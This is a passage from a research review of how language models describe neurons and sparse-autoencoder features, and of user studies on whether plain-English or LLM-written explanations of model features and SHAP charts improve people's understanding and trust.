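Puri and colleagues also looked at neurons in Llama 3.1 8B whose descriptions scored in the top 10% for predicting activations. These descriptions were only slightly better than average in clarity and responsiveness, but worse in purity. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring descriptions would therefore have kept many that covered only part of what a neuron responds to.

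The four measures also show a trade-off between neurons and SAE features. These are averages for 1,000 features of each kind, all from one layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model:

| Features | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

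The SAE features were purer than the neurons, but it was harder to find words precise enough to activate them. The larger SAE made this worse, probably because it divides concepts more finely.

The gap in faithfulness is less meaningful because Puri and colleagues multiplied each neuron's existing activation, which does little if the activation is near zero, but set the SAE features relative to the highest activation they had seen. The measure also misses features that suppress a concept. All the scores depend on GPT-4o mini, which marked the texts and agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 79% of the texts that clearly contained the concept.

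### What triggers a feature and what it causes

A description of what activates a feature can be a poor guide to how the feature affects the model's output, and vice versa. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. When the researchers amplified it, the model wrote about war. The two topics are connected, since the feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". But someone who read only that the feature responds to business text, and amplified it to get more, would be surprised.

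Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways of describing the output side. VocabProj calculates from the feature's weights which tokens it makes more or less likely. TokenChange amplifies the feature on a few random texts and records which tokens' scores change most. A language model then turns either list of tokens into a description. For all the neurons in a small model, each method needs at most a hundredth of the computation required to search for the passages that activate them most strongly.

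They tested both sides. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the model continued openings such as "I think" with the feature amplified, and then with each of two random features amplified instead. A language model had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. These are the pass rates for one group of SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B:

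| Source of the description | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest passages | 56.4% | 49.6% |
| VocabProj | 20.2% | 48.2% |
| TokenChange | 25.4% | 53.1% |
| One description written from all three kinds of data | 62.7% | 51.6% |
| The three separate descriptions joined together | 39.1% | 55.5% |

In this group, the output methods were far worse on the input test and had little or no advantage on the output test. They did better elsewhere. For one set of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, VocabProj passed the output test 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for descriptions based on the strongest passages. Combining the methods usually helped on both tests. But VocabProj still failed almost half the time on a choice between three sets of texts, so it is not yet a reliable guide to what a feature causes.

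Output descriptions can also help with "dead" features, which seem never to activate and made up as much as 29% of some SAEs for Gemma 2. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote inputs based on the output tokens and activated 62% of a sample of dead features from the model's main stream of activity, but only 9% of those from its neuron layers. One of the features they activated was about players and gameplay.

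#### What human annotators found

Six graduate students rated how faithfully the descriptions captured what activates each of 100 SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and what effects the feature has. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic tests. Descriptions based on the passages that most strongly activate a feature were better at capturing what activates it, VocabProj descriptions were better at capturing its effects, and the combined descriptions were best at both.

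The students rated VocabProj's account of the effects slightly lower than Gur-Arieh and colleagues had expected, perhaps because, they suggest, people find it hard to notice subtle changes across many short texts. In a separate check, three graduate students did the output test on 100 features, and the language model did better. The high ratings for descriptions written from the strongest passages may also be inflated, because the students judged those descriptions against the same data that the language model had used to write them.

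### A structured alternative to prose

Ordinary prose makes some of these descriptions worse than they need to be. One description of a feature that responds to the number 54 was "The presence of the sequence 54 indicating a year, time, or numeric reference", followed by a remark about events. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, write this as `[:symbol 54:]`. Their language adapts regular expressions, which programmers use to search for patterns in text, and has a small set of parts:

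| Part | Example | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol | `[:symbol color:]` | The exact text "color" |
| Lexeme | `[:lexeme color:]` | Forms of the word, such as "colors" and "coloring" |
| Field | `[:field color:]` | Members of the category, such as "red" and "blue" |
| Context | `@{:context politics:}([:symbol color:])` | "color", but only in text about politics |

A description can combine parts in sequence and can include alternatives and optional parts. For example, `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` describes a feature that responds to a politician's last name after a title.

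Boggust and colleagues compared this language with two standard ways of writing prose descriptions, using 100 features per layer from SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote and graded all the descriptions. The structured descriptions scored about as well as the prose ones overall, and scored higher on clarity than one of the prose methods for every set of features. The researchers could rule out a loss of more than 5% on clarity throughout, but on the other measures only for some features, so the statistical evidence for equal accuracy is incomplete.

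The clearest gain was in length: the median structured description had 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for the two prose methods. When GPT-4o mini described the same feature from different samples of text, its structured descriptions were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% and 0% for the prose methods. That comparison favors a restricted language, because two prose descriptions can mean the same thing in different words. But identical wording does let a simple search find duplicate features.

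Brevity can also make a description less accurate. The description `[:field musician:]`, given to a feature that responds to famous musicians such as Taylor Swift, wrongly implies that the word "guitarist" would activate the feature. Some rules are still unclear, such as whether a symbol distinguishes "fruit" from "Fruit". Boggust and colleagues also ran a small user study with AI experts, but the benchmarks involve no readers.

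### Agents that test their own descriptions

The mistake with "belt" is easy to find by testing a sentence about a leather belt. Researchers have started to give this kind of testing to *agents*, language models that can run experiments and act on the results. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It measures the real activations, scores the description on seven measures, and revises the description where it scored worst.

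The first description of one feature was about expressions of knowledge in technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responds mainly to informal French phrasing, which the description hadn't mentioned. For another feature, the agent could not choose between a description about code and equations and one about technical or scientific writing. It flagged the feature as polysemantic and kept both descriptions, which is more useful than combining them into one vague sentence.

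The overall results are weaker evidence than they look. A revised description ranked first for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the agent could make up to four revisions of each original. If the original and four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The ranking also used the same seven measures that the agent was trying to improve. A fairer test would compare only the final description with the original, on texts the agent had never used.

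Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used agents to describe neurons in a much newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A language model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- The researchers switched the neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that they considered recoverable.
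- They used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is the least impressive of the three, because "belt" would also pass a comparison with random text. The other two tests are harder to pass. A vague description is unlikely to lead to record activations, and the simulation checks whether the description captures what the model uses the neuron for, though only for strong activations.

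### Whether one description can fit a neuron

Nick Cammarata, who had the initial idea for OpenAI's 2023 project, now thinks that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, and the two sides can mean different things. By Cammarata's account, the 2023 project could interpret only 1.7% of neurons, even on its most generous measure.

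Better tools and newer network designs make neurons easier to read. After Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with modern improvements, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. According to the forum summary *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, an earlier change to the design of a language model's neurons raised the share that people could quickly explain from 35% to 60%, though it may have hidden other features.

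Cammarata also argues that many apparently unrelated responses are related. One neuron began by responding to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both share.

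It is hard to decide what counts as one job, because an ingenious person can find something in common between almost any two things. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage depends on this decision and on how many weak activations are included. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata advises against treating it as precise.

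In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the word "John" more likely, both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts that activate the neuron look unrelated, but its effect can be described in one word. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention "John".

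Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This suggests that some earlier evidence for mixed neurons came from looking only at what activates them. It doesn't confirm the 90% estimate, because a neuron could contribute one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that single neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

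IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes Cammarata's claim. *Media Monitor* also cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who co-authored the strict 2023 test of GPT-4's descriptions and considers the essay little more than a hunch. Even Tigges and colleagues, who include Cammarata, write that some neurons really are polysemantic.

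The evidence now suggests that one short description, or a short list, can cover the strong activations of most neurons in recent models. The evidence is much weaker for moderate and weak activations. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in part of the model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%, so ignoring them may be reasonable for many purposes. But a description that leaves them out is still incomplete, unlike a correct description of an engineered feature, whose formula covers every value.

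There may also be too many descriptions for a person to read. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number grows from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Even if each of those neurons had an accurate one-line description, nobody could read them all to find out why the model chose a single word.

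## Experiments in which students read engineered features in plain English

A description can pass every check against the code and still not help the reader. The closest evidence on readers of engineered features comes from two experiments by Tang and Bosch, in which college students read the features in plain English. In the first, students rated how interpretable the features were. In the second, they decided whether to follow the predictions of models that used the features.

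### Ratings from 199 students

The 2024 experiment drew on two datasets. One covers about 32,000 distance learners at the Open University, with their test scores and their clicks on course pages. The other, Educational Process Mining (EPM), logs the keystrokes, mouse actions and working time of 115 engineering students. Tang and Bosch ran Featuretools on the first dataset and TSFRESH on the second, made features by hand for both, and trained random forests to predict how the students did:

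| Data | Source of features | Number of features | Performance of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open University | Featuretools | 668, after removing constant and redundant ones | AUC 0.812 |
| Open University | Experts | 28 | AUC 0.789 |
| EPM | TSFRESH | 6,312 at first | R² 0.480 |
| EPM | Experts | 75 | R² 0.443 |

R² is the share of the variation in results that a model accounts for. The software's features predicted slightly better than a few dozen hand-made features on both datasets.

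For the survey, Tang and Bosch kept the 15 features that a decision tree ranked highest. The 199 participants had an average age of 29.6, and most had a beginner's or intermediate knowledge of AI. Each did 20 prediction tasks, five for each kind of feature in each dataset. They guessed whether a student had passed, saw the model's prediction and the real result, and rated how interpretable each feature was from 1 to 5, which is a measure of perceived understanding.

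Participants rated the experts' features as more interpretable than the software's. Tang and Bosch used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the ratings and checks whether the groups' average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. The result was *H* = 315.6, *p* < .001.

Neither the slides nor the abstract gives average ratings, so it's hard to tell how large the difference was. But *H* can be converted into the share of the variation in ranks that lies between the groups:

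$$\varepsilon^2 = \frac{H}{N-1},$$

where *N* is the number of ratings. If each participant rated 20 features, *N* was 3,980 and the difference between expert and software features accounted for about 8% of the variation. If each rated 60, it accounted for less than 3%. Either way, most of the variation was among features of the same kind, or among the people rating them. Some of the software's features must have seemed fairly clear, and some of the experts' features fairly obscure.

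#### Which features students found clearer

Tang and Bosch also looked for properties that might explain the ratings:

| Property | Finding | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Type of raw data | Scores rated highest and mouse-wheel actions lowest, with keystrokes, times, clicks and dates in between | *H* = 221.2 |
| Number of levels of aggregation | A significant difference | *H* = 82.0 |
| Aggregation function | Cumulative and proportional calculations rated highest | *F* = 38.1 |
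| How often the participant had met the function | No significant correlation | ρ = .009 |
| How common the words in the description are | No significant correlation | ρ = −.029 |

The subject of a feature therefore seems to matter more than how many operations the software stacked. If both tests covered the same ratings, the type of data accounted for almost three times as much variation as the number of levels, although it also had more categories. Tang and Bosch describe the effect of statistical methods as relatively minimal in their abstract, which is consistent with a significant but small difference.

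This complicates any comparison between the two tools, because the TSFRESH features came only from the EPM data, which includes the mouse-wheel records, and the Featuretools features came only from the Open University data. A TSFRESH feature could get a low rating because it uses wavelets or trend lines, or because few people see what scrolling has to do with passing a course. The comparison with expert features is fairer because experts worked on both datasets, although they could still choose to count test scores and ignore the mouse-wheel records.

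The result on familiar words matters most for language models, which are very good at replacing technical terms with everyday ones. If common words don't make features any clearer, this skill is less useful than it seems. But the test was weak. A correlation of −.029 with the reported *p*-value of .837 implies that it covered only about 50 descriptions, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.30 to +0.24. By the same calculation, the result on repeated exposure rests on about eight functions and provides almost no evidence. Tang and Bosch also compared the wording of different features, but to find out whether simpler words help, they would have had to describe the same feature in two ways.

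### The unknown author of the translations

It is unclear whether a language model wrote the descriptions that these students read. The slides and abstract of the 2024 paper do not identify who or what wrote them, and neither does the 2025 paper by Tang and Bosch. None of these sources mentions any language model in connection with the translations. The two researchers may have written the text themselves, as Bosch did for the earlier survey of six experts, or they may have used one of the language models available by then.

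People and language models both make mistakes like those in some of the translations, so the mistakes don't show which of them wrote the translations. The experiments are therefore evidence about short plain-English descriptions in general. How far they apply to a language model's descriptions depends on how close those are in quality to the sentences the students saw.

### Whether students followed the model

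The 2024 slides list the link between interpretability and reliance as a question for future research. Tang and Bosch studied this link in a preregistered 2025 experiment. They recruited 179 US college students online and paid each $5, with a $2 bonus for the most accurate 10%.

The participants judged whether other students had passed or failed. For each case, they saw a table of five features and their values, such as a value of 98 for "Average score student received from assessment". Tang and Bosch showed only the plain-English translations so that the software's naming conventions would not influence the judgments. For each source of features, the researchers chose four sets of five with which a random forest was right 70% to 75% of the time, so a better model for one kind of feature cannot explain any difference in trust.

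Participants first made a prediction on their own. They then saw the model's prediction and made further predictions at three levels of information: basic facts about the model, the importance of each feature, and a chart of SHAP values. After each prediction they rated their trust in the model from 1 to 5. These are the averages per participant:

| Measure | Expert | Featuretools | TSFRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
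| Correct advice accepted or wrong advice rejected | 8.71 | 7.89 | 6.77 |
| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) | 2.41 | 2.34 | 1.81 |
| Correct advice rejected | 0.88 | 1.76 | 3.42 |
| Initial trust, as labeled in the paper's chart | 3.42 | 2.70 | 3.11 |
| Switches to agreement, as a share of initial disagreements | 14.06% | 22.44% | 17.60% |
| Decision time | 31.77 s | 23.25 s | 25.07 s |

Participants made the most correct decisions with the expert features and the fewest with the TSFRESH features. They rejected correct advice almost four times as often with TSFRESH features as with expert ones. But they also accepted more wrong advice with the expert features. Tang and Bosch had predicted the opposite, because they expected machine-made features to seem sophisticated and make people defer to the model. They now suggest an "interpretability bias", in which familiar features make people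 overconfident that they understand the system and less likely to look for errors.

Students' trust in the features changed little during the experiment, and the change did not differ significantly between kinds of feature. If that holds outside the experiment, students who find a feature baffling at first will not come to trust it just by seeing it again.

#### Figures that do not agree

Several numbers in the paper conflict, and some of the conflicts affect how to read the results. Tang and Bosch give the 8.71 correct decisions as "out of 36 rounds", which would mean that participants were right less than a quarter of the time. But the three counts for expert features add up to 12:

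$$8.71 + 2.41 + 0.88 = 12.00.$$

The counts for TSFRESH also add up to 12.00, and those for Featuretools to 11.99. Four sets of features at three levels of information make 12 rounds, so each participant seems to have had 12 rounds with each kind of feature, or 36 in all. If so, 73% of decisions were correct with expert features, 66% with Featuretools and 56% with TSFRESH.

The paper also reports that the model was wrong in 9 rounds and right in 28, for a total of 37. The 28 is probably a mistake for 27, since 27 correct rounds out of 36 gives an accuracy of 75%.

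The chart of average trust conflicts with the regression. In the chart, participants trusted Featuretools features least, 0.72 points below expert features, and TSFRESH features were 0.31 points below. The regression gives nearly the same gaps but reversed, 0.315 for Featuretools and 0.729 for TSFRESH. One of the two almost certainly has its labels swapped. The error is more likely in the chart, because Tang and Bosch call TSFRESH features the least trusted in their discussion, and participants rejected the model's advice most often with those features. If so, average trust was about 3.1 for Featuretools and 2.7 for TSFRESH.

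The gaps in decision time are also larger in the regression (12.8 and 10.0 seconds) than between the averages in the chart (8.5 and 6.7 seconds), though the order is the same. Tang and Bosch describe their prediction about switching as partly supported, but they had predicted the most switching with expert features and found the least.

#### Accepting more advice, or judging it better

In Tang and Bosch's experiment, expert features led participants to reject correct advice 2.54 fewer times than TSFRESH features did and to accept wrong advice 0.60 more times, a net gain of 1.94 correct decisions. Tang and Bosch take the higher score for expert features as a sign that students are better at deciding when to trust a model if its features are familiar. But the counts suggest that participants scored higher simply because they accepted more advice of both kinds from a model that was usually right.

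We can compare the rates if we assume that the nine wrong predictions were split evenly, three for each kind of feature. An even split fits the models' matched accuracy.

| Features | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 90% | 80% |
| Featuretools | 80% | 78% |
| TSFRESH | 62% | 60% |

Participants accepted wrong advice almost as readily as correct advice with the software's features. They did a little better with the expert features, but the 10-point difference is based on only three wrong predictions, so one misleading case could have produced it.

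The totals for all three kinds of feature do not depend on that assumption. The students accepted about 78% of correct advice and 73% of wrong advice. They made the right decision in 65% of rounds, whereas someone who followed the model every time would have been right in 75%. Plain-English features, along with importance scores and SHAP charts, did not enable these students to match the model.

Decision time and switching are harder to interpret. Tang and Bosch suggest that participants spent longer on expert features because they were thinking about them more deeply, but they could equally have given up quickly on features they couldn't use. Nobody asked participants why they switched, so the high rate of switching with Featuretools features might mean that the model's advice was persuasive or that participants had little confidence in their first guess.

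The participants were also judging strangers. A student looking at a dashboard of their own work can remember the late night when they produced a burst of clicks, and might find the same feature more informative.

### What better wording could and could not repair

In both experiments, the machine-made features did worse even though students read every feature in plain English. The six experts in Bosch's earlier survey had the same trouble even with careful definitions. This suggests that part of the difficulty comes from what the software computes. Tang and Bosch similarly conclude that explanations that rely on feature values "will only be as useful (and trusted) as the features are".

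The translations could have been better, though. The translation of the mouse-click feature discussed earlier, a "correlation of a line drawn through the sequence of values", uses ordinary words, but most readers would not know what a high value means. A more helpful description would be:

> How steadily the student's clicking rose as they worked. A value of 1 means a perfectly steady rise, −1 a perfectly steady fall, and 0 no overall trend.

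A language model could write this from the code and basic knowledge of statistics, and readers would probably rate it higher than the original. So at least some of the gap between expert and TSFRESH features may come from translations that follow the formula too closely.

But the better description also makes the feature's flaw easier to see. Suppose one student's average clicks in successive blocks of actions are 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and another's are 10, 12, 11 and 13. The first student gets a value of 1.0 and the second gets 0.8, although the second clicked about ten times as much and increased by far more. The feature measures how regular the rise was and ignores its size. A reader who understands this has no reason to think that a more regular rise helps anyone pass a course. In Zytek and colleagues' terms, the better description makes the feature readable but not meaningful.

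A developer could also use different features. In the 2024 experiment, switching from the software's features to the experts' would have lowered AUC by 0.023 on one dataset and R² by 0.037 on the other. That loss seems acceptable for a dashboard that students are supposed to act on, even counting the time it takes to make features by hand. Where the loss is larger, or nobody has the time, a good description may be the best compromise.

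### The missing comparison

Neither experiment measured how much the translations helped, because no group read the features without them. Suppose students give an expert feature an average rating of 4 and a TSFRESH feature 2.5 when both are in plain English. The results would look the same whether students would have rated the TSFRESH name alone at 1, in which case the translation added 1.5 points, or at 2.5, in which case it added nothing. Tang and Bosch set out to compare features, so they had good reason to keep the wording in one style.

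No published experiment seems to have shown people the same engineered features with and without a language model's descriptions. In 2025, Tang and Bosch left the effect of "different explanation strategies" to future research, and they do not appear to have published a follow-up. *Translating Low-Level Features into Student Friendly Explanations using XAI* (Johnson and Nolan, 2026) addresses the problem of explaining features to students ("XAI" means explainable AI).

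Related experiments have not tested descriptions of engineered features. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) examines the effect of adding generated text to charts that explain a model's predictions. It notes that researchers had not measured perceived understanding and trust together for the same chart with and without such text. That is the right comparison, but the text explains a chart, and the features in the chart may already be easy to read. Boggust and colleagues' user study compared two styles of description for features learned inside a language model, and it had no group without descriptions.

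*No, this is not how it’s supposed to be* is a registered experiment in which professional software developers build a model to estimate property prices. The experiment divides them into four groups, according to whether they have a tool that explains the model and whether they see the real feature names or masked names that hide what the features mean. This separates the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of knowing what the features are.

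The same design would work for descriptions. Half of the participants would see simple features, such as average clicks, and half would see complex ones computed from the same raw data, such as the steadiness of clicks. Within each half, some would see only the feature's name, some a template's output, and some a language model's description. The template group matters because developers who decide against a language model can still generate a sentence for free with Featuretools. If the language model's descriptions helped with simple features but not complex ones, that would be much better evidence than the two existing studies provide that wording cannot make an obscure computation understandable. The experiment would not be expensive either, since the basic payments to all 179 participants in 2025 came to $895.

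## Studies that ask readers whether they understand

Most user studies of language-model explanations ask readers to rate them, as Tang and Bosch did with their translated features. Ratings don't measure whether readers have understood correctly, but a study can use them to test whether adding text changes how readers feel about a model if it also presents the same material without the text. The largest recent experiment of this kind is *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, by Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel.

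### The same charts with and without text

The preregistered experiment had 128 participants, recruited online in August 2026. Each saw seven charts about the predictions of different models, on subjects such as credit risk, bike rentals and faulty circuit boards. The charts included SHAP values, LIME scores and a heatmap laid over a photograph. Half of the participants saw all seven charts first without text and then with it, and the other half did the reverse.

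GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from an image of each chart and some background on the model. Its instructions were to cover the model's purpose, the chart type, how to read the chart, the case at hand, an analogy and the practical implications. The researchers compared the text with experts' explanations before using it, so participants probably saw better text than an unchecked system would produce.

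After each chart, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with "I understand how the model works" and with a similar statement about trusting the prediction. With text, the average understanding rating rose from 3.61 to 3.96, a gain of 0.35 points (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.43), and it rose in all seven scenarios. The average trust rating rose from 3.76 to 4.01, a gain of 0.26 (0.18 to 0.33). Excluding the 53 participants who failed at least one attention check hardly changed the results.

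The median participant gained 0.14 points in understanding, equivalent to a one-point increase on one of seven ratings. Understanding rose for just over half of the participants, stayed the same for 19% and fell for 26%.

Truss and colleagues ran an earlier round of the same survey in October 2025, with 63 other people and text from GPT-4o, an older model. Understanding rose by 0.43 points and trust by 0.30, so the effect does not depend on the latest language model.

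### Trust, and the feeling of understanding

The researchers also tested whether the text raised trust by making people feel that they understood. For each participant, they calculated the change in average understanding and the change in average trust, then fitted a line that predicts the second from the first. For every extra point of understanding, trust rose by 0.682 points. Since understanding rose by 0.351 on average, this route accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust:

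$$\underbrace{0.351 \times 0.682}_{\text{through understanding}} + \underbrace{0.016}_{\text{remainder}} = 0.255.$$

This does not show that feeling informed causes people to trust a model. The experiment varied the text, not the feeling, and participants who simply liked the text might have given higher ratings on both. Truss and colleagues offer two interpretations that fit their results equally well. The text may have helped people understand the charts, or a logical-sounding explanation may have created an "illusion" of understanding.

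The second possibility is the main objection to every study based on ratings. A placebo explanation has the form of an explanation but gives no information about the case, as in "The model rated this patient as high-risk because the patient's data match the patterns it associates with high risk." If readers rate such sentences as highly as informative ones, a high rating is no evidence that an explanation informs them. The obvious test is to give some participants a placebo, but neither Truss and colleagues nor the earlier, smaller rating studies included one.

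Some of their results do suggest that participants responded partly to the presence of text. These are the average ratings of understanding, worked out from the figures for each order:

| | Charts alone | Charts with text |
|---|---|---|
| Seen first | 3.56 | 3.91 |
| Seen second | 3.66 | 4.02 |

People who began with the text gave an average rating of 3.91. When they then saw the same seven charts without it, their average fell to 3.66, close to the 3.56 from people who had not yet seen any text. If the text had taught them how to read the charts, much of the benefit should have lasted the few minutes until they saw the charts again. They may have forgotten what they read, or they may have rated the page in front of them rather than their own understanding. Truss and colleagues point out that people who began without text gained more from it, and suggest a learning effect. But the table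 suggests a simpler explanation, since ratings of both versions were about 0.1 higher the second time.

Participants also seem to have spent too little time on each page to read carefully. The text for the circuit-board heatmap was about 200 words long, yet the median time on that page was 14.8 seconds, including the time to enter the ratings. Reading the whole text in that time would require about 800 words a minute, roughly three times the speed of most adults. At least half of the participants must have skimmed it, but this chart had the largest gain in understanding of the seven, at 0.53 points. They may have picked out the one sentence they needed, such as the one explaining that yellow marks the suspicious area. In the 2025 sample, people spent about twice as long on pages with text as on pages without it, and their average gain was only slightly larger.

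A common reply to the objection is that perceived understanding matters even if it is partly an illusion, because people are unlikely to use an explanation they think they can't follow. A manager who finds a SHAP chart baffling will probably ignore it, however accurate it is. For much the same reason, *Tell Me a Story!* asked readers how likely they were to use its narratives. The reply is reasonable, but it makes ratings a measure of whether people will adopt an explanation. Adoption is desirable only if the text is accurate, which readers' ratings can't establish. Truss and colleagues themselves recommend adding comprehension questions, tests of whether people can spot errors, and measurements of how much they rely on the model.

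### Rating one version or comparing two

Someone who rates the same chart with and without text can easily guess what the researchers hope to find. Ratings from the first half of each session avoid this problem, because each participant had seen only one version. In those ratings, the text still raised understanding by 0.35 points, but the gain in trust shrank to 0.095 (confidence interval −0.13 to 0.32) and could easily be due to chance.

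The lower precision of using half the data, which Truss and colleagues give as the reason, can't fully explain this. The estimate itself fell by more than half, and a gain of 0.26 would have been statistically significant even at the lower precision. Some of the text may also have raised trust by advertising the method. The circuit-board text, for instance, stated that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Without the two scenarios that had such favorable figures, the gain in trust over the full sessions was 0.21 instead of 0.26.

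Side-by-side comparison made an even bigger difference for Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the XAI Gap*. They used data from fitness trackers to sort people's records into "positive" and "negative" well-being, and had Llama 3 8B explain the results. The 56 participants, 39 of them from science and engineering fields, rated either a LIME chart or the language model's text from −3 to 3 on qualities such as clarity and ease of use. Then everyone saw both and rated them again:

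| Comparison | LIME chart | Text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate groups | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Everyone, side by side | −0.16 | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The difference was four times as large when people could compare the two explanations, and it was statistically significant only then. The separate groups had only 25 and 31 people, so comparing them could have missed a real difference of about a point, and the result doesn't prove that the text was no better. But ordinary users usually get one explanation, so the smaller difference is more relevant to them.

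The sample text in the paper is easy to read but appears to contain an impossible number. It explains a person's state at 4 o'clock on a Thursday and lists 287 minutes in one activity zone, although the model used hourly data. Nobody asked the participants to look for errors, so they could have rated a text as clear even if it contained a mistake like this.

The wording of the question matters too. In a pilot study, Zytek, Pidò and Veeramachaneni (2024), in *LLMs for XAI*, showed 20 people narratives and bar charts of the same SHAP values, for predictions about house prices and students' grades. Participants rated both on a five-point scale:

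| Statement | Narrative | Bar chart | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the algorithm works | 4.44 | 4.07 | 0.37 |
| The explanation is useful | 4.54 | 4.07 | 0.47 |
| It helps me know when to trust the algorithm | 3.86 | 3.09 | 0.77 |
| It is clear and understandable | 4.55 | 3.57 | 0.98 |
| It is sufficiently detailed | 4.17 | 2.99 | 1.18 |

The narratives scored much higher for clarity and detail, but their smallest advantage, 0.37 points, was on the statement about understanding the algorithm. Truss and colleagues found almost the same gain in their experiment with a very similar statement. Readers may find a text clear without feeling that they know much more about the model, so researchers who ask only about clarity will tend to report a larger benefit.

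Twelve of the 20 participants preferred the narratives overall, four preferred the charts and four had no preference. If people had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. Zytek and colleagues had also chosen the narratives they themselves rated best, so the participants did not see typical output.

#### A preference of 89.52%

The most striking preference figure comes from *illuMinaTE* (Swamy, Romano and colleagues, 2024), a system that explains predictions about whether a student will pass an online course. The prediction model uses 45 engineered features, such as how regularly students study and how they control the course videos. A language model receives descriptions of the features, the student's value for each, the importance scores, and instructions based on a social-science theory of explanation. One such theory favors causes that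 are unusual, recent and under the student's control. A second prompt shortens the result into feedback with suggestions for what to do next.

The 114 university students who took part chose among four explanations at a time, three from the new system and one standard. They picked one of the new system's explanations 89.52% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if they had chosen at random. On average, they chose each of the new explanations 29.8% of the time and the standard one 10.5% of the time. If that ratio held in a choice between two, they would pick the new one about 74% of the time. This is a clear preference, and the ratings support it. One version of the system scored 4.18 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.59 for the standard explanations.

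The standard explanations also consisted of a short text and a graph, so the study doesn't show how much text helps compared with no text. It provides better evidence that students prefer feedback with context and advice to a plain report of importance scores, although the students were imagining that the courses and predictions were their own. Swamy and colleagues report that the actions students chose would improve performance by 13.5% to 20.7%, depending on the method used to calculate the importance scores, but these figures are a model's predictions for simulated students.

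### Who gains, and whether experts want text

In the experiment by Truss and colleagues, people who rarely used tools for explaining AI gained the most from the text. They had more to learn, but they also had more room to raise their ratings. Frequent users rated their understanding higher to begin with, and someone who already answers 5 can't go any higher. Some people may also have misunderstood the question about tool use and counted ordinary chatbots, since 59% reported using these tools at least weekly in a sample recruited to exclude anyone with a doctorate.

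Trust, by contrast, rose more among people who often used AI. It also rose more among people with at least a master's degree (0.42 points) than among the rest (0.16). These comparisons were exploratory, but they are a reason not to assume that educated readers will be more skeptical of fluent text.

The only one of these studies to compare laypeople with professionals is very small. Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, present software that sends SHAP values to a language model together with readable feature names, descriptions of the features and a note on the purpose of the model. They tested it on a model that detects liver disease from blood tests. Five laypeople and two doctors rated three versions from 1 to 5 for how understandable they were:

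| Version | Laypeople | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart alone | 1.55 | 3.25 |
| Chart with generic text | 2.64 | 3.90 |
| Chart with text that uses the added context | 3.28 | 4.20 |

The laypeople gained more than the doctors, but even the best version only brought them to about where the doctors had started. Their self-rated confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose the most, from 1.6 to 3.8. Some also valued getting the text in their native language.

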